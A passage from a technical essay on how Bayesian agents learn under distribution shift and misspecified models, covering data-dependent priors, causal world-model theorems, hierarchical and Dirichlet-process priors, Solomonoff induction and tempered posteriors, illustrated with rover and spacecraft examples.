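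The repaired prior that Izmailov and colleagues call EmpCov relies on the same assumption. It gives the first-layer weights the covariance matrix αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. The prior variance is then large in directions where the inputs varied a lot, and only ε where they were constant. On noisy digits, EmpCov raised the accuracy of one Bayesian network from 32.7 to 58.3 percent. In the valve model, with ε = 0.01, it would change the prediction at (1, −1) from 0 ± 1.41 to 0 ± 0.14, although the true value is 8.

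EmpCov and a second prior, SumFilter, each help with the shifts their designers had in mind. EmpCov did little against fog or added brightness, which shift the image's average pixel value. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes an image filter's output by c times the sum of its weights, so SumFilter favours filters whose weights add up to nearly zero. It helped with fog and brightness but not with random noise. EmpCov also failed when ten pixels indicated the correct label in training but not in the test, because those pixels varied a lot in training and EmpCov therefore allowed them large weights.

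### What later work has added

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, take the opposite approach to EmpCov. They make the prior depend on the new inputs as well as the old ones, so that an unfamiliar input can widen the range of plausible weights. In a standard Bayesian model, a new input does not change the posterior over the weights until the model receives the outcome. Slavutsky and Blei report better accuracy and calibration under shift than existing methods. To train the system without shifted data, they draw many small samples from the training set, so that the inputs differ by chance from sample to sample. If two valves always moved together in the training data, however, resampling cannot separate their effects, and the result still depends on the form of the prior.

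Approximate averaging has continued to do well in practice. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested nine approximate methods on software that identifies sleep stages in rodents. They trained it on one population of mice and tested it on five groups that differed in genotype, laboratory or species. With one network, the best method raised the score, out of 100, from 89.7 to 91.9 on familiar recordings and from 76.0 to 82.5 on shifted ones. With another network, the best method raised the score on shifted recordings only from 77.1 to 79.7. Sørensen and colleagues did not test Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and most of their methods start from a point estimate, so the results are compatible with the 2021 explanation. They describe it as unsettled whether averaging reliably helps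 under shift in general.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) also reports mixed results for language models. A method that adds uncertainty after training gave the best calibration on familiar questions and under small shifts. Bayesian training from start to finish was better calibrated on three of four more distant subjects, but on engineering its calibration error was 20.4 percent, compared with 12.8 percent for the method applied after training. Benchmarks like these can show which method handles the tested shifts better, but a designer can't use them to learn the effect of an input that has never varied.

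### Causes that the records cannot separate

Even when two quantities vary freely, observing them may not show whether one causes the other. Suppose a vehicle's motor runs hot on half of all days, its supply voltage drops on half, and on 90 percent of days the two either both occur or are both absent. If heat causes the voltage drops, cooling the motor will reduce them from 50 percent of days to 10. If low voltage makes the motor run hot, or dust causes both, cooling the motor will leave the drops at 50 percent. All three explanations can fit the records equally well. An agent that starts with half its probability on the heat explanation predicts drops on 30 percent of days after cooling, and ten thousand more days of watching won't change that prediction.

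Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must resolve such questions to cope with a large enough set of changes. The simplest changes they consider are *local interventions*, which alter one variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as forcing the motor cold or adding 5 degrees to a temperature. A change may also be a mixture, which applies one of several local interventions at random with known probabilities. If an agent is told which change has occurred and chooses the best policy for every such mixture, then in almost all decision tasks of the kind they study, those policies determine the entire causal graph among the variables that influence the agent's success, together with all the probabilities in it.

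Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, give a small example that, slightly adapted, shows how this works. An agent guesses whether Y will be 0 or 1. With probability q, an experimenter forces X to be 0 and lets Y respond; otherwise the experimenter forces Y to be 1. The best guess is 1 when q is small and may become 0 when q is large. If the agent changes its guess at q = 5/7, both guesses must be equally good there, so

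5/7 × P(Y = 0 | X forced to 0) = 1/2,

which makes the unknown probability 0.7. With X forced to 1 instead, Y is usually 1, so the experimenter has to force Y to 0 the rest of the time to make the agent switch. The agent then changes its guess at q = 5/9, which means that Y is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Forcing X to 1 rather than 0 lowers the probability that Y is 0 from 0.7 to 0.1, so X influences Y. The experimenter has learned this purely by watching when the agent changes its mind.

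The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must handle interventions on every environment variable, including those it cannot observe. Its decision must not affect the environment, which is more realistic for a forecaster than for a rover. There must also be no single policy that is best under every shift, because an agent with such a policy would not need a causal model. Richens and Everitt also extend the result to imperfect policies. If each policy falls short of the best by at most a small amount δ, errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the recovered model may omit weak causal links.

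The result also implies that if the training data don't settle whether heat lowers the voltage, no learning method can guarantee good decisions under all these shifts without added assumptions that settle it. In a Bayesian agent, those assumptions are part of the prior.

Later papers remove several of the restrictions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), also by Ceriscioli and Mohan, covers agents whose actions affect their environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), by Yamin, Deka and colleagues, considers an agent that isn't told about the shift. If two environments require different actions in a state that every good policy is likely to reach, the agent's memory must distinguish them by the time the agent reaches that state, but it need not distinguish environments in which the same actions work. *Planning under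 Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) covers planning by an agent that keeps joint probabilities over its current state and the shift that may have occurred.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace shifts with goals. If an agent can achieve any goal of up to n steps with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its policy determines the probability P of each transition in its environment to within

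√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the possible error is 7.5 percentage points when P is 50 percent and 1.5 points when P is 1 percent. A very capable agent could therefore treat a 1 percent chance of failure as impossible. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes everything and that the environment never changes, which is hard to accept for a mission of several decades. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends this kind of result to average performance and partial observation, and adds that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. For example, a vehicle that has made only gentle crossings for thirty years, all of them successful, has never needed to know about steep ones.

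### Checks to run before deployment

The designer can begin by listing the inputs that never varied, including actions the agent never took. Some combinations of inputs may also never have varied, even if each input did. For measured inputs, the standard way to find these combinations is *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which the data vary most and least. For the valves, it would find no variation along (1, −1). Izmailov and colleagues confirmed on digit images that the weights along such directions follow the prior almost exactly.

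Principal component analysis can miss gaps that aren't linear. Suppose a station has recorded 1,000 nights, 100 of them very cold and 100 dusty, but none both. The correlation between cold and dust is only −0.11, so the analysis shows nothing unusual. A table that counts the nights with each combination of conditions would reveal the gap. Neither method can identify a quantity that no sensor measures.

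Next, the designer can compare each distribution's width before and after the data. If the posterior variance is close to the prior variance, the agent learned almost nothing about that quantity from the data. The result depends heavily on which quantity the designer checks. The standard deviation of the valve weight w₁ falls from 1 to 0.71, so w₁ looks partly learned, although no record bears on how the total of 2 divides between the valves. The width of the difference d does not change at all, which correctly shows that the data leave this division undecided.

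Large networks can cause the opposite error, because individual weights can remain uncertain even when the network has learned the function well. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network that multiplies its input by a sum of M products, each of two weights. The data determine the sum, but many sets of weights produce it, so the posterior variance of each weight approaches its prior variance as M grows. Comparing the widths of predictions at particular inputs is safer than comparing the widths of individual weights.

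Comparing widths before and after the data also cannot reveal a possibility that the designer left out of the model. Suppose the designer had used a single weight, applied to the average of the two valve settings. That average is 0 at (1, −1), so the model would predict exactly 0 degrees there with no uncertainty, both before and after the data.

The remaining check is to fit the model again under different priors and see which predictions move. The valve model gives the following results, once the data have fixed the sum of the weights at 2:

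| Prior for the weights | Prediction at (1, 1) | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both centred on 0, standard deviation 1 | 2 | 1 ± 0.71 | 0 ± 1.41 |
| Both centred on 0, standard deviation 5 | 2 | 1 ± 3.54 | 0 ± 7.07 |
| Centred on 3 and 0, standard deviation 1 | 2 | 2.5 ± 0.71 | 3 ± 1.41 |
| EmpCov with ε = 0.01 | 2 | 1 ± 0.07 | 0 ± 0.14 |
| True value | 2 | 5 | 8 |

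The prediction at (1, 1) is the same in every row because it rests on data, while the other two columns depend on the prior. The priors should differ in the directions the earlier checks identified, and in ways a knowledgeable engineer would find credible, since an absurd enough prior can change almost any prediction. Izmailov and colleagues tried four common families of prior at several scales, and none matched the point estimate on every kind of corrupted image.

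The designer should also work out where a decision would change, because not every prediction that changes with the prior is worth pursuing. Suppose the battery fails if it warms by more than 5 degrees, and the operator will accept a 1 percent risk. At (1, −1), a prior standard deviation of 1 for each weight gives a risk of 0.02 percent, and a standard deviation of 5 gives 24 percent. The risk passes 1 percent at a standard deviation of about 1.5. If engineers can't justify a standard deviation below 1.5, they need to move the valves separately on a test bench before launch, or find records from another probe whose valves have moved separately.

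## Choosing hypotheses and hierarchical priors

If no test or earlier record can distinguish two hypotheses before launch, the agent starts with whatever prior its designer gave it. The designer has to choose which hypotheses to include and how to spread probability over them, because an agent that included every possibility and treated them all equally would learn nothing.

### Why an agent cannot start from nothing

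*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. An agent sees that the rule leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, and must predict what it does to 0. About 288 quintillion rules fit these observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer. If the agent started with equal probability on every rule, it still gives each answer a probability of 1/19, the same as before it saw anything.

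Most people would guess 0, because "leave the number unchanged" fits the data. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), computed modulo 19, fits equally well and turns 0 into 9.

Computer scientists call such results *no-free-lunch theorems*. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) rejects the conclusion some readers draw from them, that all learning methods are equally good. In one of its examples, someone predicts on three successive mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. Every prediction rule is wrong half the time on average over the eight possible histories. But that average counts all histories equally, which amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future, and an engineer has no reason to assume this. The theorems do show that any method working from data alone must favour some patterns over others. Wilson (2025),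 in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, adds that real data lean towards patterns with short descriptions, and that neural networks do too.

### A world that contains the agent

Even a designer who accepts some bias will find it hard to include the truth in the class. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that the agent is part of its environment, so an exact model of the environment would have to include the agent and the model itself. The agent's model of itself would then be as big as the whole agent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* similarly argues that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. The problem arises even for a simple rover, because its wheels compact soil that it will cross again and its computer warms the battery it monitors.

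Demski and Garrabrant allow that a small agent might know the right physical laws and starting conditions and lack only the computing power to work out what follows. This knowledge doesn't help the agent much in applying Bayes' rule, because it may be unable to compute the probability of each observation under each hypothesis, which the rule requires.

A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected that a learner can sometimes tell two hypotheses apart without being able to simulate either. Suppose a black box takes a network of points and lines and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other, or the size of the largest group in which no two are joined. Both are very slow to compute for large networks. But the learner can find out which one the box returns by submitting a network in which every point is joined to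 every other, because the answer will be either the total number of points or 1. Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived, and that no class of hypotheses is likely to be practical to specify, be feasible to learn from and contain an exact description of the universe. The reply seems right for a machine on another planet.

Other agents make the problem harder, because each may be trying to predict the rest. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best strategies for agents with reasonable priors over that class. It uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. *Embedded Universal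 Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that predict their own actions along with their surroundings. So a class can, without contradiction, contain the agents that reason about it. But the strategies of Wyeth and colleagues are only *limit-computable*, meaning a program can approximate them better and better without anyone knowing how close it has come.

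### Priors over all programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over all computer programs that make predictions. A program n bits long gets a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight. The grain-of-truth bound limits the agent's total log-likelihood disadvantage against any such program to n log 2, which is 693 for a program of 1,000 bits. Forecasts that are off by 10 percentage points add 0.02 to this disadvantage per day, so the bound still allows them on about 34,700 days, or 95 years.

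No real machine can use this prior exactly. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable forecaster fails on some computable sequence. The adversary that makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below one half produces such a sequence. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) points out that any computable approximation to Solomonoff's method therefore loses the universal guarantee that made the method attractive.

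The length of a program also depends on the programming language, or *reference machine*. If the agent only predicts a fixed sequence, changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no such bound holds for an agent that acts. Suppose its mission lasts m steps and each action is 0 or 1. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that uses the first m bits of every program as a mask and flips the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1. All masks are equally likely, so the agent expects the same results from every policy. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural. They also construct a *dogmatic prior*, under which the agent follows an arbitrary policy because it expects disaster if it deviates.

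Ebtekar and colleagues propose choosing a reference machine that can look up everything the designer already has, such as software libraries and datasets. Someone who owns a copy of *Hamlet*, for example, needs only the title to specify the whole text. They prove that, apart from a constant, a rival forecaster can outperform Solomonoff's method on this machine only to the extent that the rival's code contains extra information about the data. Sterkenburg is sceptical of the whole ideal, because any method that runs on a real computer counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's under some choice of reference machine and time limit. The advice to approximate Solomonoff therefore gives a designer very little guidance, and he thinks it is more useful to work out what a method assumes and where those assumptions would fail.

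### What coarse evidence leaves in place

Even when the hypothesis class includes the truth, an agent may not reach it if the evidence lumps categories together. Suppose a vehicle's prior is that the ground ahead is 50 percent sand, 30 percent gravel and 20 percent rock, while the true shares are 20, 30 and 50. A survey can measure the share of one type but cannot tell the other two apart. The vehicle accepts the measured share and divides the remainder between the other two types in the prior's proportions, a rule called *Jeffrey conditioning*.

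The vehicle can drill at a random spot. Drilling gains 1 unit of value on rock, loses 1 on sand, and costs 0.25 everywhere.

| What the survey measures | Sand | Gravel | Rock | Expected value of drilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 30% | 20% | −0.55 |
| The share of sand | 20% | 48% | 32% | −0.13 |
| The share of gravel | 50% | 30% | 20% | −0.55 |
| The share of rock | 31% | 19% | 50% | −0.06 |
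| All three shares (the truth) | 20% | 30% | 50% | +0.05 |

Drilling would be profitable, but no survey of a single type would lead the vehicle to drill. Gyenis, Rédei and Wroński (2026), in *Uncountably many conditionally inaccessible decisions exist in every finite probability space*, prove that decisions like this exist exactly when the true distribution lies in the prior's *Bayes blind spot*, the set of distributions that the agent cannot reach by one such update on partial evidence. Shattuck and Wagner (2022), in *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot*, give a simple test for this. The true distribution is in the blind spot if no two outcomes have the same ratio of true probability to prior probability. Here the ratios are 0.4, 1 and 2.5.

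Exact ties are rare, so the blind spot contains nearly every distribution. *Having a look at the Bayes Blind Spot* (Rédei and Gyenis, 2019) showed this for finitely many outcomes. Shattuck and Wagner extended the result to countably infinite sets of outcomes. They also found that the priors in a list still share a large blind spot, so an agent that uses several rival priors doesn't escape the problem.

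This result is less serious than it sounds because it concerns a single update on coarse evidence. A survey that measured all three shares would give the vehicle the truth at once. Gyenis and colleagues also prove that if every partial survey leads to the wrong decision, the prior alone would have led to it too. The designer's best remedy is a sensor that distinguishes the categories the decision depends on.

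### When an approximate class is enough

The bound on total loss holds against every hypothesis in the class, whether or not any of them is true. An agent with a false but good approximation in its class will therefore predict nearly as well as that approximation. But even the best hypothesis in the class may predict poorly. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* returns to the agent that assumes a coin has a fixed bias, and shows it one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The agent never settles on a good forecast. After seven flips, it gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the next eight flips are all tails. It then gives tails a probability of 65 percent, and the next 16 flips are all heads.

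Demski and Garrabrant list other problems that can arise when none of the agent's hypotheses is true: the posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities may be uncalibrated, and estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes may be wrong. Some researchers therefore prefer infra-Bayesianism, which represents beliefs as sets of probability distributions.

A hypothesis class is adequate for a mission if at least one member predicts the relevant quantities closely enough everywhere the agent might go. A rover, for example, needs a reasonable forecast of how much its wheels will slip at a site it has never visited, but not a model of every grain of sand. To support such forecasts, the designer has to describe how new sites relate to old ones.

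### Eight sites and a ninth

Suppose a rover has made 100 drives at each of eight sites. Its slip rate is the share of wheel rotation that doesn't move it forward. Within a site, the slip rate varies from drive to drive with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the rover can estimate each site's mean with a standard error of 0.005. The eight site means average 0.20 and have a standard deviation of 0.05.

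An agent that treats all 800 drives as data from one site will forecast a mean of 0.20 at the ninth site, with an uncertainty of 0.005/√8, or ±0.0018. This forecast is correct only if all sites are the same.

A *hierarchical prior* treats each site's mean as a draw from a wider population whose own parameters the agent also learns:

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²), and yⱼ ~ Normal(θⱼ, σ²).

Here θⱼ is the true mean slip rate at site j, yⱼ is the measured one, and σ is the measurement error of 0.005. The population of sites has mean μ and standard deviation τ. Taking τ as 0.05, the eight sites determine μ to within √((τ² + σ²)/8), or about 0.018. The ninth site will also differ from μ by about 0.05, so the uncertainty in its forecast is

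√(0.05² + 0.018²) ≈ 0.053.

This is thirty times wider than the pooled forecast. If the hierarchical model is right, the pooled agent's 95 percent interval will contain the ninth site's true mean only about 5 percent of the time. The mistake is easy to find beforehand, because the eight measured means vary ten times as much as measurement error would explain.

The two-level model depends on the designer judging the sites to be *exchangeable*, meaning that renumbering them would not change the joint probability the designer gives to their slip rates. De Finetti proved in the 1930s that an infinite exchangeable sequence has the same probabilities as independent draws from one unknown distribution. The designer therefore needs to believe only that nothing known in advance distinguishes the sites, not that nature picks them at random. The model separately assumes that the population distribution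 is normal.

The models also learn at different speeds. Suppose the first drive at the ninth site gives a slip rate of 0.30. The pooled agent moves its estimate from 0.20 to 0.2001, and would need 800 such drives to get halfway to 0.30. An agent that ignores the other sites moves to 0.30 ± 0.05, but had no forecast before that drive. The hierarchical agent gives the new drive a weight of 0.053²/(0.053² + 0.05²), or 53 percent, and gets 0.253 ± 0.036.

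Statisticians call this compromise *partial pooling*. The weight on a site's own data depends on how much data it has. With 100 drives, that weight is τ²/(τ² + σ²), or 99 percent, so the other sites barely affect its estimate. With four drives, σ is 0.025 and the weight falls to 80 percent.

### Learning what varies and what doesn't

Goodman, who invented grue, also described a kind of knowledge he called an *overhypothesis*. For example, someone who opens several bags of marbles and finds only one colour in each will expect the next bag to be uniform too, even if its colour is new. They can then predict the rest of that bag from a single marble.

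Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum turned this into a hierarchical model in *Learning Overhypotheses with Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2007). In a version with two equally common colours, black and white, a parameter c controls how mixed the bags are. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is black is

(c/2 + 1)/(c + 1).

If c is 0.1, nearly every bag has one colour and the probability is 95 percent. If c is 100, every bag is close to half and half and the probability is 50.5 percent. The agent can learn c quickly, because one bag that yields ten marbles of the same colour favours 0.1 over 100 by about 300 to 1. Kemp and colleagues used the same idea to explain how children learn that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape.

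The rover can use an overhypothesis about how danger varies between sites. If earlier sites were either safe throughout or dangerous throughout, one wheel failure at a new site is a strong reason to stop. If the same number of earlier failures had been spread evenly over all sites, one more would give the rover little reason to stop.

### Leaving room for a new kind of site

A hierarchical model can still be badly wrong about the population. Suppose one site in 20 is loose sand, where the slip rate is about 0.60. The chance that none of the first eight sites is sand is 0.95⁸, or 66 percent. In that case, under the normal population model with τ fixed at 0.05, the probability that the ninth site's slip rate exceeds 0.5 is about 1 in 130 million. If the agent instead estimates τ from the eight sites and allows for its uncertainty about τ, the probability is still only about 1 in 2,600.

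The *Dirichlet process*, which the statistician Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973, reserves probability for kinds that the agent has not met. After n sites, the next one belongs to a known kind with nₖ members with probability nₖ/(n + α), and to a new kind with probability

α/(n + α).

With α = 1 and eight sites, a new kind has a probability of 1/9, or 11 percent. A *base distribution* describes what a new kind might be like. If it spreads slip rates evenly between 0 and 1, the agent assigns a probability of 5.6 percent to a new kind with a rate above 0.5. That is close to the true 1 in 20, but only by luck, since the designer chose both α and the base distribution. If the base distribution stopped at 0.4, the agent would still expect new kinds but would assign zero probability to loose sand.

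The reserved probability falls to about 1 percent after 100 sites and 0.01 percent after 10,000. It shrinks because the model assumes that each kind has a fixed frequency, so kinds that haven't appeared in a long record must be rare. That assumption fails if the environment changes and new kinds of ground form.

Even with fixed frequencies, an operator should consider the chance of meeting a new kind over many future sites, not just the next one. When α is 1, the chance of meeting at least one new kind in the next m sites after n sites is m/(n + m). This chance is 50 percent for the next 100 sites after the first 100, and also for the next 10,000 after the first 10,000.

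For a fixed α, the reserved probability also does not depend on how many kinds the agent has found. After 100 sites, it is 1 percent whether the sites were of two kinds or forty. One remedy is to learn α from the data. Another is to use the *Pitman–Yor process*, which reserves (α + dK)/(n + α), where K is the number of kinds so far and d is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1 and d = 0.5, the reserved probability is 2 percent after two kinds and 21 percent after forty.

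### Priors learned from many environments

Designers can also train a neural network to act as if it had a suitable prior. They draw an environment from a simulator, generate a record, hide the next outcome, and adjust the network to give that outcome a higher probability. They repeat this with millions of environments. This training raises the average log-likelihood, which is highest when the network gives each outcome its true probability given the record. A perfectly trained network therefore reproduces the Bayesian predictive distribution, with the simulator's mix of environments as the prior.

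TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, learned in this way from millions of artificial tables. On real classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an even broader attempt from 2024, in which Grau-Moya and others trained a network to approximate Solomonoff's predictor using only the output of random programs, without any real data. Cowsik and others extended this work in 2026 with a generator that evolves during training.

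Even an untrained network has a prior. According to Sterkenburg, Mingard and colleagues found in 2025 that a standard network with random weights tends to compute simple functions. Sterkenburg regards this as a starting point, because it leaves open which kinds of data a preference for simple functions suits.

A learned prior can be no more accurate than its training environments. If the simulated sites differ with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the real ones with 0.05, about 32 percent of real sites will lie more than 0.05 from the population mean, but the learned prior will put that share at about 1 percent. Adding simulated sites with the same spread will only increase the network's confidence in the wrong value. Varying the spread from one simulated planet to the next would help, because the network would then learn to estimate it from the sites available.

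Training on real environments avoids the simulator's mistakes, but it still requires the assumption that the next environment resembles past ones in some way. In the hierarchical model, that assumption is exchangeability. Ebtekar and colleagues apply their counting argument to whole problems to show that if every sequence of problems is equally likely, the problems already solved give no information about the next. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with a random rule for the numbers 0 to 18. Any creature that gives a wrong answer dies. After three days, all the survivors have the first three answers right, but only one in 19 survives the fourth.

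### Too few environments, or the wrong ones

The eight-site calculation took τ as known. If the agent has to estimate τ from the same sites, its forecast is very wide when there are few of them. The table gives 95 percent ranges for a new site when the measured means have a standard deviation of 0.05, with an uninformative prior on μ and τ and negligible measurement error.

| Number of sites | τ known to be 0.05 | τ estimated from the sites |
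|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±0.12 | ±0.78 |
| 3 | ±0.11 | ±0.25 |
| 8 | ±0.10 | ±0.13 |
| 30 | ±0.10 | ±0.10 |

With two sites, the forecast is too wide to be useful, since slip rates normally lie between 0 and 1. With one site, the agent can't learn anything about τ however much it drives, so it has only the designer's prior for τ. That prior deserves as much care as any other part of the design, because a long mission may make thousands of drives but visit very few environments that are really different.

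The new site may also differ from the old ones in a way known in advance. Mission planners usually visit the safest ground first, so a crater wall visited ninth is not exchangeable with the eight plains before it. The designer can include the known difference in the model, for instance by letting the expected slip rate increase linearly with slope. Then only the deviations from that line need to be exchangeable.

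If the eight sites have slopes of 1 to 8 degrees in one-degree steps, and the deviations have a standard deviation of 0.05, the forecast at 4.5 degrees has an uncertainty of 0.053. At 20 degrees the uncertainty is 0.13, but only if the straight line continues that far. Under the survey vehicle's hypothesis B it would not, because wheels suddenly start failing on steep ground.

### Adding a hypothesis after launch

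Someone may later think of a hypothesis that the designer left out. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this case, because it can't raise a probability from zero. In *"Reverse Bayesianism": A Choice-Based Theory of Growing Awareness* (2013), Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that the agent make room for the new hypothesis by scaling down the probabilities of all the old ones in the same proportion, so their ratios stay the same.

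The survey vehicle assigns a probability of 99 percent to hypothesis A and 1 percent to hypothesis B. Suppose engineers then think of hypothesis C, a flaw that makes wheels fail on 1.5 percent of gentle crossings and 80 percent of steep ones. If they give C 10 percent, A falls to 89.1 percent and B to 0.9 percent, which keeps their ratio at 99 to 1. Scaling down the existing hypotheses to make room for a new one is the reverse of ordinary updating, which rules out possibilities and scales up the rest.

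Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much probability C should get. The engineers must also decide whether their 10 percent already takes the 10,000 crossings into account. If it is the weight C should have had at the start, the vehicle has to update it on the old record. That record contains about 100 failures, as A predicts, whereas C predicts 150, so it favours A over C by roughly 14,500 to 1 and C drops below 0.001 percent. If the 10 percent already reflects the record, this update would count the same evidence twice. To calculate the update, the vehicle needs its original records, or a summary detailed enough to give their likelihood under a hypothesis nobody had thought of when the summary was made.

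Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that rationality does not always require keeping the old ratios. Suppose B's 1 percent came from steep-ground tests of a hundred wheel designs, and the engineers thought of C because they realised that the soil in those tests was too soft. The same discovery undermines the reason for B's low prior, so B's probability should rise relative to A's. A vehicle that automatically kept the old ratios would leave A and B at 99 to 1. Someone can correct this only if the designer recorded where each prior came from.

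## Updating when every hypothesis is wrong

Until someone adds a missing hypothesis, an agent can only update the probabilities of the ones it has, and all of them may be false. If they are, Bayes' rule still produces an answer, usually a confident one.

### The nearest hypothesis wins

Suppose the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution g, and neither of two hypotheses, A and B, matches it. Each observation then changes the log-odds of A against B by an average of

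KL(g ‖ B) − KL(g ‖ A).

If A is nearer to g in KL divergence, this average is positive and the agent eventually becomes certain of A, even if A is a poor description. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) considers an agent that thinks a coin lands heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time. If the true rate is 60 percent and 60 of the first 100 flips are heads, the evidence favours 80 percent by about a trillion to 1. The agent's forecast is then off by 20 percentage points, and more flips won't improve it.

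Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved more generally that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up concentrated on the hypotheses nearest to g. Berk also showed that the posterior need not converge if more than one hypothesis is nearest. This happens to the two-hypothesis agent if the coin is fair, because 20 and 80 percent are equally far from the truth. The log-odds follow a random walk, and after 10,000 flips there is a 96 percent chance that luck alone has pushed the odds past 1,000 to 1 in favour of one of the two.

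*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters. Such theorems need stronger conditions than those for correct models, and if those conditions fail, the posterior can stay away from the nearest hypothesis for a long time.

### Nearest for which conditions?

When a model predicts outcomes from inputs, its KL divergence from the truth is an average over the inputs that occur, so the "nearest" model is the one closest to the truth in the observed conditions.

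Suppose a rover assumes that its slip rate rises linearly with the slope angle s, in degrees, while the true average is 0.05 + s²/1000. It has made 10,000 drives, spread evenly over slopes from 0 to 10 degrees, and individual drives scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best-fitting line is 0.033 + 0.01s, which stays within 0.017 of the true average on those slopes. At 20 degrees, the line gives a slip rate of 0.233, and the rover's uncertainty about that figure is only 0.003, but the true average is 0.45.

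If the drives had covered slopes from 0 to 20 degrees evenly, the nearest line would have been twice as steep. An agent that picks its own routes therefore influences which false hypothesis it ends up believing. Economists call a stable combination of such a belief and the actions it supports a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

Berk's theorem also requires a fixed source of data. The coin in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* doesn't meet this requirement because it alternates between runs of heads and tails, each twice as long as the last. An agent that assumes a fixed bias therefore has no stable best fit. After 1,023 flips, 341 of them heads, its posterior for the probability of heads has a mean of 33.4 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The next 1,024 flips are all heads, but the agent keeps favouring tails for the first 341 of them. By the end of the run its posterior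 is 66.7 ± 1.0 percent, more than 20 of its earlier standard deviations away, and the next 2,048 flips are all tails.

No fixed bias stays a good approximation to these runs, but predicting that each flip would match the previous one would have been wrong only nine times in the first 1,023 flips. Discounting old flips would also help, as it does in other changing environments.

### Right centre, wrong width

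Even in the observed conditions, a misspecified posterior can have the wrong width. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that, with many observations, the posterior for a parameter θ is approximately normal. Its centre is an estimate of the nearest value of θ, and its covariance is

V⁻¹/n,

where V measures how sharply the average log-likelihood falls away from its peak. But if someone repeated the whole experiment many times, the estimate would vary with covariance

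V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n.

J is the covariance of the *score*, the gradient of a single observation's log-likelihood. Statisticians call this second expression the *sandwich covariance* because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. If the model is correct, J equals V and the two expressions agree. *Variational bagging* (2025) concludes that when the model is misspecified, nobody should expect a 95 percent posterior interval to contain the nearest value 95 percent of the time.

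In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, an agent estimates an average and assumes that readings scatter around it with a variance of 1. If the true variance is σ², then V is 1 and J is σ². With a true standard deviation of 3, the agent's 95 percent interval is a third as wide as it should be and contains the true average only 49 percent of the time. With a true standard deviation of 0.5, the interval is twice as wide as it should be. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) reports that posterior variances in hierarchical models can also be too large, too small or right. The designer therefore can't assume that a wrong model always makes the agent overconfident, though overconfidence is the more dangerous error.

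### Counting the evidence for less

Suppose a probe takes 100 independent temperature readings, but a logging fault writes each one to memory 100 times. The agent treats the 10,000 entries as independent. If a single reading has a standard deviation of σ, the agent calculates a standard error of σ/√10,000, or 0.01σ, for the average. The correct standard error is σ/√100, or 0.1σ, so the agent's 95 percent interval is ten times too narrow and contains the true average only about 16 percent of the time.

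A *tempered posterior* can repair this. It raises the likelihood to a power w, often called the *learning rate*:

P_w(h | D) ∝ P(h) P(D | h)ʷ.

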